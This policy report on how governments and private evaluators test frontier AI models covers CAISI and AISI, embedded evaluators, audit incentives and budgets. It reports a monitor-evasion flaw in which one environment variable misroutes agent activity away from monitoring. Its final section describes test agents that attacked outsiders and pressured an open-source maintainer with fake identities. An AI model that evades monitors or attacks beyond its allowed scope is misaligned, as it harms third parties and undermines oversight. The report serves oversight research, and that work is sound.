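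The June ban on Anthropic's models already raised this problem. Lutnick lifted the ban after saying that the company had dealt with the government's security concerns, but Financial Express cites a news agency report that linked the ban to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had taken concerns about Anthropic's safety to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. A published assessment from CAISI might have shown whether the danger justified the ban.

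### A law for the centre

On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) says the bill would authorise $20 million a year for the financial years 2027 to 2032, double what Congress had provided for 2026. An authorisation sets a limit, and Congress must vote separately to provide the money. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it.

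A committee vote is an early step. AP's description of the centre in November mentioned no new law.

A founding law would make it harder for a president to abolish CAISI, and Transformer expects the stability to help with recruitment. But Transformer also says the bill would mostly let CAISI continue its current work. Neither account of the bill mentions a fixed term for the director or a duty to publish. Without those, the law would not have saved Burns's job or kept the reports public.

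The bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote growth. The alternatives have conflicts of interest too. The Energy Department has expertise in national security, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Anthropic is fighting a designation made by the Pentagon. Since almost every suitable department has some interest in AI companies, the rules that protect the centre matter more than which department houses it.

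Britain already has rules of this kind for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances. The Treasury funds the office, which regularly publishes forecasts that embarrass the Treasury. The law requires it to publish its forecasts, and the Chancellor cannot dismiss its leaders without the consent of a committee of MPs. Parliament could give AISI similar protection without making it a regulator, though AISI would still depend on ministers for its budget and on developers for access.

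### A duty to publish

A duty to publish would need exceptions. The White House had a reasonable security concern in June, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a browser could help attackers do the same. Budd's letter allows for this too. But the same concern hardly applies to a count of how often a Chinese chatbot repeats Communist Party narratives, and Khanna says those results disappeared as well.

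The law could require CAISSI to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 90 days of a model's release. If officials removed something for security reasons, the summary would have to mention the removal and name the office that ordered it. An inspector with security clearance could check whether the reason was genuine. The AI Action Plan's instruction to CAISI is much weaker, because officials can decide when publishing evaluations of Chinese models is "appropriate".

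A more limited version of the duty would also help. Each year, CAISSI could publish how many models it tested, how many serious flaws it found and how many of those the developers fixed. These totals would include tests that found nothing, and they would not reveal any methods of attack.

### Separating the judge from the rule-maker

Under Trump's executive order, the director of the NSA helps set the classified threshold for a "covered frontier model" and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that outsiders can't catch mistakes. Even good testers make mistakes, as AISI did when it misconfigured part of its Zero Energy network.

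An official who controls both the threshold and the verdict could also favor or punish particular companies. Suppose the threshold is 60 tasks out of 100, and a model from a company that is suing the government solves 57. The official could lower the threshold to 55, and because the benchmark is secret, the company might never find out. The official could also raise the threshold to spare a company that the president likes.

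Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term agreements. They have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who receive models early, which would make it harder for officials to favour their friends.

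The proposal protects evaluators' independence from developers better than their independence from the state. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the Pentagon would choose and pay the organisations that check one of its own agencies. A laboratory that answers to the Energy Department would be a safer choice, and several such laboratories already handle classified work. Congress could also let the assessors send their findings directly to its intelligence committees, so that the committees would know if the NSA overruled the assessors.

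Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks both are manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure facilities. Time may be the harder problem, since the order gives the government at most 30 days with a model. The assessors could check the benchmark and the threshold before any model arrives, which would leave only the scoring to review within the 30 days.

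## Could independent private evaluators do the job instead?

In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Four months later the private evaluator METR published a blunt review of Anthropic's safety claims, and it didn't need an official's permission to do so. Some private evaluators have begun to work inside developers, where they can examine systems that outside testers never see. If private evaluators can do the testing, governments may only need to pay for it or set the rules.

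### Working inside the developer

Until this year, outside evaluators mostly sent prompts to a nearly finished model from their own offices. An embedded evaluator usually works on the developer's premises and computers, and can read internal documents, question staff and examine the systems around the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, recommends giving embedded evaluators the same access as the developer's own staff who assess similar risks.

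Developers use new models to write code and run experiments long before releasing them, and a model can do damage in that time. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

METR tried the idea first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Anthropic's software sorted each agent's activity by where it came from. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read from the computer they run on, could put an agent's activity in the wrong category, where the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw was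 in the sorting software rather than the model, so even an outsider with a perfect copy of the model would have missed it.

The second attempt went less well, and showed that working inside a company is not much use without time and the right records. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They could not question the model involved, and there was so much material that they had AI agents read most of it. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' reports were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

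Private evaluators also offer variety. A developer can bring in one group that studies deception and another that studies biology, and the two groups may have different blind spots. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditors would keep society from relying entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors need more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the developer, but nobody yet knows how to reach the top two levels.

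Embedding evaluators also has a security advantage, since the model can stay on the developer's computers. In an August update, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year. The key only gave access to public models, but a developer would reasonably worry that another stolen key could give access to an unreleased one.

### The promises of September

In his 12 September essay calling for slower AI development, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" the same day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

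The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. It is two pages long, and President Trump signed it with executives of the six companies that made the pledge. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

- systems that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
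- an internal team that checks whether those systems work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

If an AI agent starts attacking another company's website during a test, the first layer should detect it. The second layer should detect if the monitor was switched off by mistake, and the third should detect if the internal team has grown careless. The fourth is there in case managers ignore what the other layers find.

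The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set up a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor and agree on an easy test.

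### What each evaluator may see and publish

Anthropic has gone furthest, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects, cannot see the embedded team's work. Anthropic withholds customer data, legal advice and the design of its models, which it fears might leak because evaluators may also work for its rivals.

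The right to publish was harder to agree on. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because a detail that helps explain a risk can also be a trade secret. Anthropic ended up with three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest tier, with employee-like access and similar rights to publish.

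OpenAI named its evaluators a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| Evaluator | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff, with access like an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can remove narrow categories of information |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
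| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, records and employees | Two reports, minus confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Controls its own report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |

METR is also working with OpenAI, on the narrower task of looking for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, will study what happens inside models as they train. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so the work is closer to consulting than to an audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire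 for more than $5 billion.

Apollo's terms show how the details of an agreement can limit what an evaluator publishes. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that information was missing but not what it was.

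Critics thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mother Jones was harsher, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But Transluce, which has no reason to exaggerate the limits of its own project, also concedes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

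In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, Apollo may be unable to answer its main question of whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. The complaint also counts slightly in the arrangement's favour, because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its limits in public and used that right less than three weeks after the pilot was announced.

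Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI let in credible evaluators when no law forced it to, and that it has not yet done what Altman promised.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

The best example of what such work produces is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models well behaved.

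METR's conclusion is much less reassuring than Anthropic's, even though both called the risk low. If the risk is low only because current models lack the ability to get around safeguards, rather than because the safeguards are strong, it could rise as models improve. Models improve every few months, so METR's reason for agreeing may soon no longer hold.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. Some of its doubts came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. Even a careful reader without private access would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

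Outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement of those examples. The review is also only partial evidence that embedding helps, since METR published it five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's reports from outside. For an earlier report, METR read a draft of the company's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, as described in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Much of the value may come from having a patient reviewer read confidential documents, whether or not that reviewer is embedded.

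METR assessed whether a developer's whole argument held together. Governments have published little like this. AISI's reports on named models mostly give test results, such as how many steps of an attack a model completed. The American centre's staff might be able to produce an assessment like METR's, but they would need the White House's permission to publish it.

METR's work has also influenced the debate. In November it published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. According to NPR, the report alarmed researchers, some of whom called for new regulation.

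### Conditions for trusting them

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
- Developers should bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
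- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Developers can ask for redactions, but only for a limited time and for narrow reasons such as security or privacy.
- Developers should not punish evaluators for unflattering results, and evaluators' funding should survive such results.
- Evaluators should have the access of a senior employee who does similar work, including private conversations with staff.

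Some of the signatories run evaluation organisations that could win more work if developers accept the letter's conditions. The conditions are still sensible, and nearly every current arrangement fails to meet at least one of them. For example, SecureBio cannot publish freely, and OpenAI's evaluators lack the required access. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting them all, though it does not cover the design of the models.

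Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. But the two companies had also announced a business partnership in December 2025, in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use Claude and help other companies adopt it. Accenture therefore earns money when its clients choose Claude, and could lose some of that income if its evaluators find a serious flaw in the model. The partnership looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the letter rules out.

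Accenture does not depend on Anthropic for its revenue. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. A small firm with one big client would be under more pressure. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* notes that the deal is not exclusive, and Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers. But evaluating more developers would not remove the separate pressure created by the sales partnership.

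METR covers its own costs and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. These evaluators avoid relying on fees from the companies they inspect, but donors are then paying for inspections of some of the world's richest companies, and they can stop giving if they lose interest.

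Developers also decide who gets access and for how long. OpenAI had to approve each Transluce employee, and it decides on every request for more access. Its projects with Apollo and Transluce have end dates, and the accord would not oblige it to invite either group back. Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such contracts would reassure developers, but they would make the evaluation nearly worthless, because the developer would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were bad.

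Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners are government officials or work for a regulator, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. GovAI's paper draws its precedents from nuclear power stations, meat plants and drug factories, where the inspectors also generally work for the state. These examples support putting inspectors inside AI companies, but only weakly support letting the companies choose them.

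The paper's recommendations would make private evaluation considerably stronger. Evaluators would examine, at a minimum, how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, what it lets those agents do, and whether its models are aligned. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A developer that refused a request for information would have to explain why. It could remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would tell readers if a cut affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish how it planned to fix the problems. Serious concerns would go to the company's board and, as the system matured, to a government body if the board failed to act.

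Private evaluators can't replace government in enforcement. An evaluator can tell a board that the company's monitoring doesn't work, but if the board disagrees, only a public authority can make the company act.

### Who should pay the auditor?

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many plants to choose and pay a private firm to do a yearly environmental audit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system and published the results as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

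The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers changed several things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer shop around.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than the usual price.
- Independent technicians returned to some of the plants and measured the pollution again.
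- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Technicians checked and found that 29% of readings for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely, which would bring that figure down to about 6%. Plants also cut their pollution by a modest average of about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

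Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement came mainly from the incentives rather than from hiring better people. This is encouraging for AI, which has few qualified evaluators.

The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because it introduced random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat measurements together. Auditors may have become honest because the plant no longer paid them, because they had enough money to do the work properly, or because they knew someone might check. A government that copied only the central fund might get much less of the benefit.

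Anthropic itself says that funding for evaluators should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", which would copy one part of the reform. For example, companies could pay a compulsory levy into a fund that hires the evaluators. Random assignment would be harder because there are so few evaluators and some specialise in a single danger. A public body could still choose from the qualified ones and rotate them.

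Repeat checks may be the part that most needs a government. Suppose AISI repeated a random fifth of the private tests that developers rely on. An evaluator who softened the results of five tests would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8⁵), and AISI would need far fewer tests than if it did all the work itself. However, the behaviour of an AI model is harder to measure again than pollution from a chimney. Two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions about whether a model is deceptive, so checks would work best for tests with a clear score.

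### When government checks the testers

Other industries have combined private testing with public supervision for decades, with mixed results.

The closest model for routine AI tests may be the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST and its Canadian partner have run since 1995. A company that wants to sell encryption products to the American government picks a laboratory from an approved list and pays it to test the product against a published standard. Officials review the laboratory's report before they issue a certificate, and they can remove a bad laboratory from the list. The company still pays its own tester, as plants did in Gujarat, but the tester also has to satisfy the officials.

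The programme's weakness is that it is slow, and companies have sometimes waited more than a year for a certificate. If they fix a flaw in the meantime, the new version may need another review, so a government agency may have to choose between a certified product with a known flaw and a safer one without a certificate. With waits this long, a frontier model could be obsolete before it was certified.

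Certification can also miss serious flaws. In 2017 researchers discovered that widely used security chips made by the German company Infineon had been creating keys weak enough for an attacker to break. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 national identity cards. Some products with the flaw had been certified under this programme. The laboratories had done the checks the standard required, but those checks did not cover the flaw. AI has fewer agreed standards than encryption and more unknown dangers, so an evaluator who only works through a list would miss even more.

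Aviation shows the risk of delegating too much. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do some of its safety work for it. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor pushed the plane's nose down. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that the FAA had supervised the company poorly. The committee cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did safety work for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential "undue pressure".

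METR's staff are in a better position than Boeing's delegates, because Anthropic does not pay their salaries or decide on their promotions. The delegates are more like the internal team in the White House accord's second layer. But the FAA's experience also matters for governments that hire outsiders, because a regulator that leaves the technical work to others can lose the knowledge it needs to tell when they are wrong. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

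In car safety, by contrast, American manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the law's minimum standards. The government then buys some cars from ordinary dealers, so manufacturers can't send specially strengthened ones, and has contractors crash them. The public gets a star rating, and the regulator can order a recall if a car turns out to be unsafe. AI testers could similarly buy access to a released model without telling the developer, in case the developer had given them a better-behaved version.

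The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private body funded by insurers, crash-tests cars. In 2012 it introduced a harder test, in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury models tested did well, and manufacturers redesigned their cars. Insurers fund the institute because they pay for accidents and so profit from finding out which cars are dangerous. This may be the best way to fund private testing. It would work for AI systems that delete files or leak data, but less well for a catastrophe, which no insurer could afford to cover.

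| System | Who picks the tester? | Who pays? | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The manufacturer, from an approved list | The manufacturer | Sets the standard, approves laboratories, reviews reports |
| Aviation | The manufacturer, with FAA approval | The manufacturer | Sets the rules, supervises, keeps some decisions |
| Crash ratings | The government | Taxpayers | Buys the cars, designs the tests, publishes the results |
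| Insurers' crash tests | Insurers | Insurers | Nothing |
| White House accord | The developer | Left open | Nothing |

Like the insurers' tests, the accord gives the government less to do than any of the public systems in the table. But under the accord, the people who choose the tester have something to hide.

### What the rules require

Some laws and codes already go further than the accord. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. There are exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer chooses the evaluator, but the AI Office can still demand documents, test the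 model itself and fine the company.

Illinois' SB 315 is stricter about audits. It requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, which set out how developers will manage catastrophic risks. Such an audit can show that a company did what it promised, but a company that promised very little could pass easily. Legislators or a regulator still need to decide what a good framework contains.

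California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside evaluators, but they do not have to hire an auditor. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The state needs expertise to find problems in those summaries, and a report from an embedded evaluator would make the problems much easier to find.

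In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Court disputes with OpenAI can take years to settle, but a judge can order the company to hand over records that a private evaluator such as Transluce has to ask for. Lawsuits could also make evaluators' work harder, because a court might demand their notes. Charnock and colleagues give the example of the bank Capital One, which had to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. A developer that fears this may tell its evaluators less, so a law that requires audits should also specify who can use the findings in court.

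The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that this work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026). The bill would give the state a larger role than the accord does, and the NSA a smaller one than Trump's June executive order does. The agency could use private evaluators for much of the testing and check a sample of their work, but it would still need the security agencies for anything that depends on classified knowledge.

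## Can governments match the staff, money and speed that testing needs?

Even a government that leaves most testing to private evaluators needs people who can spot a bad test. If it also runs its own tests, it has to compete with developers for a small group of experts and be ready to test new models that arrive weeks apart.

### Budgets

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. Mint reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025, which would last three to four years at £66 million a year.

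The American centre received $10 million for the financial year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, while the number of developers with testing agreements rose from two to five. Transformer puts AISI's budget at almost six times the centre's, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at about eight times. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times the centre's $10 million. The estimates presumably use different years or exchange rates, but even the lowest is striking because most of the leading developers are American.

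METR, a private evaluator, has about 35 employees and recently secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Its funding has grown quickly since October 2024, when METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $17 million from a group of donors.

These figures cover different things, so they are a poor guide to who spends most on testing.

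| Organisation | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66m | One year's public funding |
| American centre | $10m | One year's public funding |
| METR | About $71m | Money promised over six months, with no stated period for spending it |
| Epoch AI | $22.7m | One gift in October 2026 for general support |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m | Grants to outside researchers since late 2023 |
| OpenAI's non-profit arm | $7.5m | Charitable gifts in 2024 |
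| Anthropic, with Accenture | At least $1bn | Anthropic's planned spending over five years |

Epoch AI mostly studies trends in AI, so little of the gift listed on its *Funders* page may go to security tests. Developers and philanthropies jointly set up the AI Safety Fund, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. OpenAI gave $7.5 million in 2024, and its largest gift was $1 million to that fund, Investor.bg's *OpenAI е дарила 7,5 млн. долара преди преструктурирането си през 2024 г* reports. That total leaves out the salaries and computers of OpenAI's own safety teams, so it doesn't show that OpenAI spends less on safety than the American government.

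Anthropic's plan better shows what a developer can afford. Its average planned spending per year is 20 times the American centre's budget, and it covers an arrangement with only one outside firm.

### Pay

Most job offers from the AI Security Institute (AISI) are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its 2026 job advert, *Expression of Interest*. AISI can pay this much because it adds a "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. At the top of the range, the allowance is £70,395 on a base salary of £74,605. The Alan Turing Institute offered only £45,505 to £51,465 in June for a post in LASR, the government's joint laboratory for AI security.

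Developers pay far more than AISI. Many of AISI's staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars, The Indian Express reports. Even METR, a nonprofit, advertises salaries of up to $503,000, more than two and a half times AISI's maximum. That maximum was £145,000 in 2026, the same as in *Research Scientist*, IT Jobs Watch's copy of a 2025 AISI advert. Between the two years, the base salary for the top level rose by £5,835 and the allowance fell by the same amount.

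AISI competes for staff by offering early access to models, direct influence on government and freedom from pressure to ship a product. It also sponsors visas and can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. Some staff call their time there a "tour of duty", and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that he wanted the American centre to attract people on the same basis. Short terms make it easier to recruit people who would not accept a government salary for a whole career, but the government then has to replace them. AISI's careers page, for example, now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist.

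Avoiding conflicts of interest can be expensive too. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion.

AISI could afford higher salaries. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their pay and pensions would cost about £17 million a year, roughly a quarter of AISI's funding. Doubling the pay of the top 20 would add at most £2.9 million, or less than 5% of its funding. Ministers might find it hard to defend paying a tester far more than the prime minister, but that problem is more political than financial. The American centre, by contrast, is short of money. Its $10 million would not quite pay for 20 people at METR's highest salary.

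Higher pay would not create many more experts, at least at first. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire because of a shortage of talent, not money. METR's $71 million would pay all 35 employees its highest advertised salary for about four years. If AISI matched that salary, it might simply hire staff away from METR.

### What an evaluation costs

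Running an automated test can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's Zero Energy network cost a median of $168. Other tests need much more computing. METR allowed up to $10,000 a run when it tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. When METR checked the apparent gains by two of the six models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, it found they were random noise. Building such tests and checking their results take expert time.

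Suppose five engineers worked full-time for the five months it took to build Zero Energy, about 4,000 hours in all. Suppose also that their time was worth $150 an hour, the rate METR used for human labour in its training test, and that an expert needs ten hours to read the record of each run.

| Part of the evaluation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Running one model 12 times | About $2,000 |
| Reading the 12 records | $18,000 |
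| Building the network | $600,000 |

The runs make up about 0.3% of the total cost. If AISI used the network for ten models, each evaluation would cost $80,000, including a share of the building work. If it could use the network for only two, each would cost $320,000.

AISI has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares the programme with other researchers and could not spend that money on salaries. The machines are useful for AISI's own experiments and for open-weight models, but less so for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which normally runs on computers that OpenAI controls.

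Private evaluators depend on developers for computing as well. METR uses "significant free tokens", meaning developers let it run their models without charge. Buying the computing would make METR more independent, but some tests would be very expensive. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra took 200,000 hours of computing. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost $600,000, the same amount a donor gave Epoch AI in July for its computing budget.

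### Tests that wear out

METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would take. It gave Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a rating of 12 hours, twice that of the leading model from two months earlier. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the range of plausible values ran from 5 hours to 66. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

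AISI had a similar problem with its practice networks. In April it warned that networks without defences would no longer be hard enough to tell the best hacking models apart. The Zero Energy network had defences, but two models beat it every time in AISI's first published results. AISI can still use it to find out when open-weight models catch up, but it will need a harder test to find the limits of OpenAI's next model. Some of its staff therefore have to build the next test while others run the current one.

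Governments can also slow their own work by reorganising departments. When the Prime Minister did so in July, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned in Computer Weekly that such a change takes 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". He wanted assurances that AISI would keep its momentum. Its later work on Zero Energy suggests that it did, though it might have done more without the reorganisation.

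### Secrecy

Classified work makes hiring harder. According to the *Careers* page of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a Counter Terrorism Check or Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting, the highest level, usually requires at least ten. Not every job needs clearance, so AISI can hire researchers from abroad, but they may have to wait two years to work on anything secret. The 2025 advert copied by IT Jobs Watch required Security Clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting, so it excluded most foreign experts.

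A government can reduce the problem by keeping the secret part of a project small. Engineers without clearance can build the software and run ordinary biology or hacking tests, while a few cleared specialists write and grade the questions that depend on secrets. This works less well when the specialists need help understanding a surprising answer but can't show it to the people who know the model best.

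Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. When AISI publishes a test, outside scientists can notice ambiguous questions or that the model had too little time, but nobody outside government can check a classified test. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the secret work of GCHQ and could examine AISI's too, although it would need technical advisers to judge the tests.

Ordinary parliamentary scrutiny of AISI has not always been easy either. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. The committee wanted to discuss AI and the future of work, so secrecy is unlikely to explain the delay.

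### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. An AI agent assigned a hacking exercise had started to target real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute was comparing two practice networks by running seven models on them, in 122 runs altogether. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against outsiders. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

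In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer in charge, who refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. But the agents' behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI was slow to notice it.

AISI had connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible by the intended route, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted it had been too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved.

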